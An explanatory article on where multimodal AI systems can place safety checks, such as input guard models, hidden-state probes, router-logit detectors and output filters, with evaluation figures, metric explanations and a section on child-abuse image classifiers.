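# Where to make the safety decision in a multimodal AI system: at the input, inside the model or at the output

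## How a multimodal system handles a request and where it can be stopped

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text. Vision-language models answer questions about photographs, image generators make pictures from written descriptions, and voice assistants hold spoken conversations. Developers set rules on what these systems should not help with or depict, and enforcing those rules means deciding for each request whether to let an answer through.

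A multimodal system can make the safety decision at several points. An input classifier, which is a separate model, can check the user's text, image or audio before the main model, called the generator, responds. A probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal vectors, can check the request while the generator processes it. The generator itself can refuse. An output filter, another separate model, can check what the generator produced. Many input classifiers and output filters are guard models, which are language or multimodal models that developers have trained to classify content against a written safety policy.

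The location of a safety check matters because it determines what information the check can use. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, which is also the basis for a controlled experiment. A user uploads a photograph of a dish and asks, "How do I serve this dish?" The request is harmless if the food is fresh, but if it has spoiled, a helpful answer could make somebody ill. "Describe this dish" is harmless even when the food has spoiled. A check that reads only the photograph must treat both requests about the spoiled dish alike, so it either blocks the description or allows the serving instructions. If the check reads only the words, it cannot tell fresh food from spoiled. Harm that depends on the combination of image and text, and cannot be detected from either alone, is called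 joint harm.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose the photograph of the spoiled dish goes to Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three modules. An encoder turns the photograph into vectors that capture what is in each part of it. In the next step, the projection, a small network compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the size that the language model uses. The language model receives the resulting vectors as visual tokens, in the same sequence as the question's tokens (words or pieces of words).

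The language model processes that sequence layer by layer, computing a vector called the hidden state for each token at each layer. This pass over the request, called prefill, ends with a prediction of the first token of the answer. During decoding, the model adds that token to the sequence, predicts the next one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, divide this flow into five checkpoints, according to where a safety mechanism takes its evidence.

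| Checkpoint | What there is to read | For the spoiled dish | What can decide there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before input | Raw image, audio and text | The photograph and the typed question | Input classifier |
| After encoding | Encoded features of image and text | The look of the food, the question still separate | Probe or similar detector |
| After projection | Visual tokens in the language model's space | The same content in the format of the language model | Probe or similar detector |
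| During inference | Hidden states of the language model | Food and question combined, then the answer taking shape | Probe; the generator's refusal |
| After output | The generated answer | Serving instructions, or a warning not to eat it | Output filter |

Research is spread unevenly over these points. Li and Zhan sort earlier methods into the scheme, including some built for text-only models. Six work before input, seven during inference and two after output. The two checkpoints in between have one method each.

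Refusal does not fit neatly into Li and Zhan's scheme, which classifies external safety mechanisms, because a refusal is the generator's own behaviour. It forms during inference but is visible only in the output. Refusal and the probe share a checkpoint but work by different mechanisms, so the probe can flag the spoiled-dish request while the generator still writes the serving instructions, or score as safe a request that the generator declines.

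A check late in the flow can also miss part of the request. In most language models of this type, each token draws only on the tokens before it, and the image usually comes before the question. The hidden states at the image positions therefore contain nothing about the question, however deep in the network a probe reads them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3-VL and a smaller model, SmolVLM2. When they swapped the question and kept the sequence length fixed, the states at the image positions did not change. The last token of the prompt is the earliest position whose state reflects both the food in the image and what the user wants to do with it. An input classifier sits earlier in the flow, but if it is a multimodal guard model, it avoids this limit by running its own analysis of the image and text together.

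The middle checkpoints are also less clearly separated in real models than in the diagram. Qwen3-VL takes features from three different depths of its encoder, projects each set separately and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so "after projection" refers to several points, some of them inside the language model. Other models have no separate encoder and feed lightly projected patches of the image straight into the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared these encoder-free models with ordinary ones and found that they needed more training compute to reach the same quality on multimodal data, but that the gap shrank with scale. Extrapolating, Chen and colleagues predict that the gap closes at around 10²² operations of training compute, about a thousandth of what they estimate for a recent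 flagship model. In an encoder-free model, the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work. A safety check designed to read encoder features would have none to read, and its developers would have to look for the same information in those early layers.

Most chat products show the answer as the generator writes it. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba on a detector that reads the generator's hidden states, notes that a verdict on the finished answer therefore comes too late to keep the user from reading harmful text. The PGuard detector can give a verdict on the request at the end of prefill, before any answer exists. It can then give another at each new token, using the same pass that predicts the next token. A separate output filter can also check a streamed answer, but it has to run repeatedly as the text grows.

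### Image generators and speech systems

A vision-language model takes in media and answers in words. An image generator takes in words and produces an image, and the harm usually lies in that image. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes how Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, generates an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the system creates a block of random noise. A network then removes noise in steps, typically 50, with the prompt vectors steering each one. Finally, a decoder converts the result into a picture.

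Four of the five checkpoints carry over to image generation. A check can run on the prompt, the encoded prompt, the partly formed image during denoising, or the finished picture. The projection step has no close counterpart. The prompt reveals less about the output here because the starting noise is random. The same prompt can give an acceptable picture on one run and an unacceptable one on the next, and a classifier that uses only the prompt cannot predict which a given run will produce.

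The content of the picture settles early, though. Liu and colleagues steered the first denoising step with a violent prompt and every later step with an unrelated, harmless one, and the finished image still contained blood. After that first step, the image still looks like plain noise to a person. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that makes use of this early settling. At every step, many generators compute their internal response twice, with the prompt and without it, and use the difference to push the image towards the prompt. The check measures that difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 and makes one decision after step 15 of 50, so a blocked request never reaches the remaining 35 steps. Like a probe on a language model, it runs during inference, but it examines an unfinished image instead of text. A diffusion generator also can't decline in words,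 so a written refusal has to come from a language model placed in front of it.

The available checkpoints in a speech system depend on which of two kinds of pipeline it uses. In most deployed systems, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), speech recognition writes a transcript, a language model composes a reply in text, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. Developers can run an ordinary text classifier on the transcript or the reply. But the classifier misses emotion, intonation and speaking rate because only text passes between the components. As *TASTE2* (2026) notes, these cues never reach the language model either.

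End-to-end models take in sound and produce sound without a transcript in between. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) traces their spread to OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024, with more than a dozen new systems in the two years after it. Many are full-duplex, meaning that they listen and speak at the same time. The model now receives the tone of voice, but no text passes between components, so a developer who wants to check a transcript has to produce one separately. Because a transcript leaves out the sound itself, *AudioGuard* (2026) uses a detector on the raw waveform, for properties of the voice and harmful noises, and a text classifier on the transcript.

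The change causes the most difficulty for output checks. A text filter can wait for the end of a sentence before checking it. *SentGuard* (2026), which studies a text-only filter of this kind, notes that unsafe content in audio may unfold with no sentence boundary to mark where to check it. The terms "before input" and "after output" also become less clear when the user is still talking while the system answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on a full-duplex voice model, describes checks on both sides during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

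### Perception, reasoning and output filtering

People often describe the places for safety checks as perception, reasoning and output filtering. Perception covers the checkpoints before input, after encoding and after projection, while the system is still taking in the photograph or the voice. Reasoning corresponds to inference, and output filtering is the check after output. These terms match the checkpoints roughly, but they can mislead in a few places.

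Components other than the generator can also reason. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a family of guard models for text, images, video and audio that return a safety label, the policy categories the content violates, and a written critique explaining the verdict. Such a model placed before the generator is an input classifier by position, but it may reason about the spoiled dish at greater length than the generator does.

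A check during inference also does not need to do any reasoning of its own. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of a hidden state. It uses what the generator has computed so far, but the probe's output determines the decision, and the generator may never use the information the probe found. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in speech models. When a reply should have changed because the speaker was a child or had slurred speech, or because a bystander was present, the models usually detected the cue but answered as if it were absent, so better perception would not have fixed those failures.

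The position of a check alone does not show whether it evaluates the request or the reply. For example, Li and Zhan's detector reads hidden states during inference to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

### Several checks at once, and how to score them

Deployed systems run safety checks at more than one point. The system card for OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a video generator, lists safety models that run on the prompt, the output frames, the transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks both before and after the model generates an image. PGuard supports a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a separate guard model that reasons and uses more compute.

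So the dispute is over which check should get the strict threshold and the computing budget, and which result should stand when two checks disagree. The order of the checks matters because later stages can still stop a request that the input classifier lets through, but they can't recover the answer to one it blocks. For example, if the classifier blocks every request that shows spoiled food, the generator can't warn the user that the food is unsafe to eat.

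Comparing checks takes a common way of counting mistakes. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and a check gives these results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Most checks produce a score and block whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. A check that blocks everything, for example, has perfect recall. One way to compare checks is to fix the false positive rate and measure recall at that rate. Li and colleagues fix it at 5%, which allows at most 15 wrong blocks among the 300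 harmless prompts in their test.

Many papers instead report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of blocked cases that were harmful. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test set as well as on the check. It is 0.70 in the table above, but it would be 0.86 with only 100 harmless requests and the same 80% recall and 5% false positive rate. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for ranking checks.

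AUROC is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

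A check with a high AUROC can still be weak in practice. One of the probes that Zhang and colleagues tested on unseen images had an AUROC of 0.89. At the threshold they had set in advance, it blocked 3.0% of the harmless requests and caught 41.3% of the harmful ones. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would block a third of harmless requests and so be unworkable for most products.

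## The case for checking the input first

Some content is harmful whatever the user asks about it. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that possessing it is a crime in most places and that each viewing harms the children in the images again. If a user uploads such an image, a general-purpose product should block the request, whether it is for a description, a caption or an edit. The developer can make that decision from the image alone, so there is no reason to pass the image on to the generator.

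An input check also acts before the generator runs, so a blocked request produces no partial answer for the user to read and no finished picture that a later filter might miss.

Because the check is a separate model, a developer can put the same one in front of any generator, including a rented one that the developer cannot retrain. The developer can also update the check without changing the generator. *OmniGuard* reports that training the generator itself for safety takes more time and compute, can weaken its reasoning, and requires expensive retraining whenever a new problem turns up. OpenAI's image generator had one such problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a bioweapons expert judged a few generated images accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy specifically for images, and a separate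 safety model applies it to everything that enters or leaves the generator.

### Known images and new ones

The simplest input check looks for copies of images already identified as abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes how to do this with perceptual hash matching. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. Resizing or compressing an image changes its fingerprint only a little, so the copy still matches, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces each image to a 256-bit fingerprint, and two images match if their fingerprints differ in fewer bits than a set threshold.

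A developer needs the matching software and a list. PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA are two common choices of software. The lists come from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects reports of abuse material, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A match is strong evidence because people have already verified the original. But the method can't recognise images that aren't on a list, including most new ones, whether they came from a camera or an image generator.

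Detecting abuse in new images requires a trained classifier. In the commercial service documented in Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and Hive then deletes the image so that it stores no illegal material. A classifier uses only the embedding to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other products use proxies for abuse, such as the estimated age of the people shown. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that these products miss material that doesn't match their proxies, and that an engineer choosing a product usually can't find out which approach the vendor took.

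Fingerprint matching and classifiers work well together. OpenAI has matched uploads against material flagged by its own child safety team and against a library from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software. It has also run Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for images that are in neither collection.

### OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, free to organisations that pass vetting. It scores how likely an image is to show abuse, based on visual features. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated, which can help staff decide what to review first. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

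OpenAI (2026) took the unusual step of publishing it with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. Platforms had relied on very few classifiers to detect new abuse images, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that the other developers publish no model cards.

The evaluation on real uploads compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to 19%. The new classifier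 would therefore roughly halve the number of images people have to review, but it would not find more abuse.

Three companies also tried the classifier in their own products, which is some evidence that it works outside ChatGPT. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The video service invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. These numbers measure different things, since the 72% is precision, the 90% is recall on one kind of material, and the number of bans depends on invideo AI's own rules as well as on the classifier.

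On the labelled test images, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It missed images in the first group between two and a half and four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, since researchers have found them for years in text moderation and image filtering, but nobody can check without published figures. Matching images against a list is less exposed to this kind of error because it doesn't involve a judgement about the people shown, but it can only find what somebody has already listed.

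AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports two more limits that OpenAI states. The 48% figure comes from images uploaded to ChatGPT and may not apply to other services. A score alone also cannot establish that an image shows abuse, so a person with expertise has to review it. An organisation can use the classifier only if it is able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), which announces the classifier's integration into a free review tool.

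Blocking at the input still makes sense when flags need review, because the service can block an upload on its score at once and leave the decision to report the user to a reviewer. A wrong block denies the user one answer, while a wrong report accuses somebody of a serious crime. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare abuse images are among all uploads.

### When the same image can be harmless

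Few images are like CSAM in this respect. A photograph of a knife, a wound or a bottle of pills is acceptable with most questions but dangerous with a few. The main objection to input checks is that the system cannot tell from a raw image, such as the photograph of the spoiled dish, what the user will do with it.

The objection applies to checks on the image alone, but an input classifier can also be a guard model that reads the image and the text together. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision was an early example. In an example from *OmniGuard*, the words "I want to fly" and a picture of a person standing on a rooftop are each harmless, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. A guard model that receives both can respond to the combination before the generator writes anything.

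OmniGuard's developers built it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of larger ones. They collected more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video, audio and image-text pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe, with the unsafe ones also labeled by policy category. Large expert models received each example with its correct label and wrote a critique explaining the verdict. The developers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts all four media, to reproduce the label, the categories and the critique. One version has 3 billion parameters and the other has 7 billion. At run time the guard also receives the text of the safety policy. On 15 benchmarks, *OmniGuard* reports that the larger version had the best overall results in every medium, and that the smaller one matched or beat much larger general models such as GPT-4o. The only combination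 of media in the training set is image with text, so the benchmarks on video with text and audio with text test whether the guard can handle combinations it wasn't trained on.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, start similarly, with 181,000 examples and reasoning written by larger models, then add reinforcement learning. They sample several answers from the guard for each training example and keep only the examples on which the answers disagree, since these lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guard receives half a point for a correct verdict on the user's prompt and half for a correct verdict on the generator's response. If both verdicts are correct, reasoning longer than a target length reduces the reward. An answer with a mistake carries no length penalty, so training doesn't push the guard to shorten its reasoning on cases it still gets wrong.

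The table gives average F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts. The second column shows the 7-billion-parameter guard, and the third shows a larger general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues did not train as a guard.

| Input | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B | Best other guard tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 76.9 | 84.3 (Qwen3Guard 4B) |
| Images, with or without text | 92.4 | 47.4 | 76.1 (GuardReasoner-VL 7B) |
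| Video, with or without text | 81.2 | 45.4 | 71.3 (GuardReasoner-VL 3B) |
| Audio, with or without text | 86.0 | 83.6 | none |

The comparison with the general model supports specialised training, because being able to process video is evidently not enough to make a model a usable guard for video. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, Qwen3-Omni scored zero, correctly flagging essentially none of the harmful clips.

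The image score needs more caution. Four of the five image benchmarks come from collections that also supplied training data, so the guard was trained on similar pictures labelled in the same way. It would probably score lower on a new product with its own policy. A guard for all media can also perform worse than a narrower one. Qwen3Guard, which handles only text, did better on text, and SafeWatch, a video guard, was more accurate on two of the three video sets where Zhu and colleagues could compare them. On one of those sets, SafeWatch scored 79.8% and the all-media guard scored 57.4%. The image average also mixes pictures alone with pictures that come with text, so it does not show how well the guard detects joint harm, and measuring that requires tests built for the purpose.

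### Speech: the transcript or the sound

For spoken input, a developer can check a transcript or the recording itself. Transcription is easier because many text guards are available, and some tools require it. For example, OpenAI's free general moderation model accepts text and images but does not classify audio, so a developer who relies on it for a voice product must transcribe the speech first.

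Zhu and colleagues argue that the sounds a transcript leaves out are essential for identifying some risks. "Open the door" can be a request or a threat depending on how the speaker says it, but the transcript is the same either way. The transcript also omits information about the speaker, such as whether the voice belongs to a child. A recording of a scream or a gunshot may produce no transcript at all.

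OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both take the sound directly. GuardReasoner-Omni's audio results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Audio benchmark | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| VA-SafetyBench (audio) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Nemotron | 81.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
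| MuTox | 42.2 | 45.4 | 35.2 |

The scores near 100 are weaker evidence for checking the sound than they look. AdvBench began as a list of harmful text requests, and when the harm is in the words, an accurate transcript preserves it. The original list also contains no harmless requests, so a guard that blocks everything would get a perfect F1 on it. One of OmniGuard's two audio-only benchmarks has a related weakness because it consists of a text benchmark's prompts read by a speech synthesiser. It fairly tests whether a guard can follow a spoken request, but the synthetic voice adds no anger, second speaker or background noise that would change the right verdict.

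MuTox, a collection of recorded speech labelled for toxicity, is closer to the problem that a transcript creates. The best F1 on it is 45.4, even though Zhu and colleagues included MuTox data in training. Part of the drop may come from the mix of toxic and harmless clips, which affects F1. Still, all three models were tested on the same clips, and specialised training raised the score by only about ten points over the general model, so access to the sound does not ensure that a guard uses it well.

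GuardReasoner-Omni's results don't show how much better a guard works on sound than on a transcript, because Zhu and colleagues did not run the text-only guards on transcripts of the audio benchmarks. A direct test would give one guard the recordings and another the transcripts, then compare their recall at the same false positive rate. It would include clips with harmless words but harmful sound.

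Until a developer has such a measurement for their product, the sensible choice is to run both checks, as AudioGuard does. The transcript check covers spoken requests for dangerous information, where the harm is in the words. The sound check covers cases where the voice or background sound matters.

VoxSafeBench found that speech models often ignore cues they have detected, which is also an argument for a separate check. A developer can, for example, have the system switch to a stricter policy whenever an input classifier detects a child's voice, whether or not the generator would have acted on that cue.

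### Harm that appears only in the result

A guard that reads the whole request still has no access to the answer. Hidden intentions are a separate problem. A user who conceals the purpose of a harmless-looking question conceals it from the input guard, the generator and the output filter, but the later checks can at least take into account what the system is about to provide.

In image generation, checking the prompt can stop many violations before an image is made. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, generated the images, and counted how many of the violating ones the prompt check would have stopped. In standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 generated images broke the rules, and the check would have stopped 529 of them (77.2%). In thinking mode, where the system reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image,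 the check would have stopped 222 of 464 violating images (47.8%).

Despite the lower figure, thinking mode produced violating images less often, in 6.7% of cases compared with 22.0%, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The remaining violations plausibly came from the prompts that least revealed the harm. OpenAI also chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary users' prompts would give different numbers. Even so, when the generator decides more of what to draw, the prompt is a weaker guide to the final image, and a check of the prompt alone will miss more violations.

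## The case for reading the model's internal representations

An input guard model has to interpret an image and a question together, and the generator then repeats that work. By the end of prefill, the generator has identified the spoiled food, interpreted the question and combined the two, because it needs all of that to write an answer. A small classifier can start from this result instead of from pixels and words. It may also benefit from the generator's greater ability, since a guard with a few billion parameters can miss a detail in a photograph that a generator ten times its size detects.

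The same harmful request can also arrive in many forms, such as English text, Korean text, speech or a photo of a written note, and an input guard needs training examples of each. The generator has to extract the meaning from all of them, so its later layers may represent them in similar ways. A probe trained on one form might then recognise the others.

The detector in *PGuard*, a recent example, had an average F1 of 0.741 on eight sets of image-and-text requests when it read the hidden states of the generator Qwen3.5-9B. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states, scored 0.638, and Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter guard model, scored 0.474. On text-only requests, PGuard was level with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a strong separate guard, at 0.836 against 0.834. PGuard's three versions flagged on average between 0.11% and 0.60% of ordinary harmless image-and-text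 requests.

Llama Guard 4 is a weak baseline for images, though. Zhu and colleagues measured its average F1 at 38.8 on their image benchmarks, about half the score of the best earlier guard they tested. PGuard's result therefore shows that hidden states hold much of the necessary information, but not that reading them beats the best input guards. How the hidden states are read also matters. PGuard's simplest version, which classifies each position in the sequence separately, averaged 0.635 on the image-and-text sets, compared with 0.735 and 0.741 for the two versions that also use information from earlier positions.

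### Encoder outputs and fused states

"Internal representations" can mean the output of the encoder or the hidden states of the language model, and a check on one has access to much less information than a check on the other. SafeCLIP (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a detector that uses the output of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text descriptions. For each image, CLIP produces a single summary vector that vision-language models usually discard. SafeCLIP compares this vector with descriptions of toxic content and flags the image if they match, which adds very little delay.

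A check on an image encoder's output can use better features than a classifier that starts from raw pixels. But the encoder's summary vector is the same whatever the user asks, so SafeCLIP still can't detect harm that arises only from the image and the request together. An audio encoder's output has the same limit when the request comes separately as text.

To detect joint harm, a probe normally reads a fused state, a hidden state that depends on both the image and the request, such as the one at the final prompt token. The image positions hold fused states only if the request comes before the image. When Zhang and colleagues put the question before the image, the hidden states at those positions in the deep layers changed with the question.

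A probe can sometimes detect joint harm even without a fused state. Zhang and colleagues gave a probe two separate states, one computed from the image alone and one from the text alone, and it recovered most of the accuracy of a probe on the fused state. This works because a linear probe adds up evidence. If spoiled food and a request to serve it each raise the score, the total is highest when both are present. A probe's success on joint harm is therefore weak evidence that the generator itself represents that harm.

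### Building a linear probe

Fitting a linear probe takes four steps, and the generator stays unchanged throughout.

1. The developer runs a collection of requests through the generator and saves a hidden state h for each one, usually at the final prompt token of a chosen layer. Each h is a list of thousands of numbers.
2. People or a stronger model label each request as harmful or harmless.
3. A standard regression finds a weight for every number in h, together with a constant b, so that the score s = w·h + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results.
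4. The developer scores a separate set of harmless requests and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, lies above it.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the regression gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the request to serve the spoiled dish produced the state (0.9, 0.2), its score would be 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. If the request to describe it produced (0.4, 0.5), its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2. If 95% of the harmless requests scored below 0.6, the developer would set the threshold at 0.6, and the probe would block the request to serve the dish and allow the request to describe it.

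Zhang and colleagues used 60% of their data to fit the weights, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the final test. They fitted probes at four depths of each model and kept the depth that worked best on the training data. The threshold in step 4 guarantees a 5% false positive rate only for requests similar to those the developer used to set it. If real users send different pictures or phrase their questions differently, the scores can shift, which can change the false positive rate.

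### A classifier on the visual pathway

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds a classifier, the Visual Guard Module, into the vision-language model. The module takes the language model's final-layer states at the image positions, pools them into one vector and passes it through a small two-layer network. The network outputs a category, such as "property crimes" or "safe", with a probability. When the model refuses, it can show the user the detected category.

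The module trains together with the encoder, the projection and small add-on weights in the language model, unlike a probe added to an unchanged generator. Lee and colleagues collected 6,689 images and wrote 14,246 requests and responses covering five combinations of harmless and harmful images and text, including pairs that are harmful only together. They used about 10,200 of these for training and added 10,000 ordinary examples to limit over-refusal. The resulting models include SafeLLaVA, built on LLaVA-1.5, and SafeQwen, built on Qwen2.5-VL.

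SafeLLaVA-7B answered 8.8% of the harmful requests in the HoliSafe test, compared with 79.1% for the original LLaVA, and it refused harmless requests no more often. However, these figures measure the generator's text, which the module's verdict does not control. The module also reads only the image positions, so it can't account for the improvement on joint harm, where the share of harmful requests answered fell from 91.2% to 12.1%. The drop is better evidence for training the generator to refuse than for reading its states.

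Lee and colleagues tested the classifier separately, pairing every image with the same request for a description. The six models they trained had accuracies between 89.0% and 90.4% and average recall between 73.4% and 82.6%. Many of the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

Scores were much lower in an outside test. On image benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 56.8 for SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B and 50.1 for SafeLLaVA-13B, compared with 92.4 for their own guard, which had the advantage of training on similar pictures. On video, SafeQwen scored 85.0 and 81.5 on two sets of crime and violence clips, where the harm is visible, but 51.2 and 36.9 on two sets that pair video with text. F1 scores from different sets are hard to compare, but the pattern is what one would expect from a classifier that uses only the picture.

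### Router scores in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether these scores, called router logits, can be used to identify harmful requests.

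Their detector collects the router logits from all mixture-of-experts layers at the final prompt token and fits a linear probe to them. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the probe has 6,145 parameters, one weight for each of the 6,144 logits and a constant. They trained it on 1,000 HoliSafe requests from each of the five combinations, plus 200 ordinary questions about images. If the probe's estimated probability of harm reaches 0.4, the system returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the generator answers as usual.

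The table shows the percentage of errors on HoliSafe. An error is a refusal for harmless requests and an answer for harmful ones.

| Request | Qwen3-VL alone | Qwen3-VL with detector | Kimi-VL alone | Kimi-VL with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Harmful only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
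| Harmful image, harmless text | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |
| Both harmful | 15.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 33.6 | 4.4 | 67.8 | 5.4 |

The detector nearly eliminated errors on joint harm, but it quadrupled Kimi-VL's refusals of harmless requests. Kimi-VL's accuracy also fell from 43.0% to 37.0% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. A likely reason is that the detector blocked harmless questions, although randomness in the generated answers may also have contributed.

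A probe on the final-layer hidden states of Qwen3-VL worked almost as well as the router detector. It had an AUROC of 0.989 and an average error of 5.3%, compared with the router detector's 4.4%, but it refused 9.5% of harmless requests. Hidden states may therefore be an alternative for models without experts, which have no router logits. The information was also spread widely through the network. Detectors that used only the early, middle or late layers caught joint harm about equally well, and using a random half of the experts worked almost as well as using all of them.

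Yang and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of harm look alike inside the model by leaving one combination of image and text out of the detector's training. Without examples of joint harm, the share of such requests that Qwen3-VL answered rose from 2% to 32%, still below the 50.5% without a detector. Without examples of harmful images with harmless text, the share rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, almost the same as with no detector. When requests with harmful text were left out, the detector still caught most of them. The different kinds of harm therefore look only partly alike inside the model, and a developer can't assume that a probe trained on harmful questions will recognise harmful pictures.

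Detecting harm in the router logits proved much easier than preventing it by changing them. When Yang and colleagues pushed Qwen3-VL towards experts associated with refusal, the average error fell only from 33.6% to 32.1%. Changing other internal states can work better. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) identifies individual neurons whose activity separates toxic from harmless image-and-text inputs, and weakens each neuron in proportion to how well it separates them. Harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5% on average. But such a method changes how the generator writes, whereas a probe doesn't alter the answers it allows.

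### Comparing what the image, the text and both together predict

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGuard, a detector that needs no harmful examples for training. FlowGuard runs the generator three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and with the image and text together. Each run produces a probability for every possible first token of the answer. These probabilities already show whether the model is likely to comply or refuse.

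Two unrelated detectors are called FlowGuard. The one discussed here, by Yeon and colleagues, works on models that take in images and answer in text. The other, by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), checks the unfinished picture inside an image generator during denoising.

Call the three sets of probabilities P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard reduces them to four numbers:

- **Influence of the image:** KL(P_both ‖ P_text), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the combined prediction favours tokens that the text alone made unlikely.
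- **Influence of the text:** KL(P_both ‖ P_image), the same comparison with the image-only prediction.
- **Agreement:** 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference between 0 and 1.
- **Gain in certainty:** the average entropy of P_text and P_image minus the entropy of P_both. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is.

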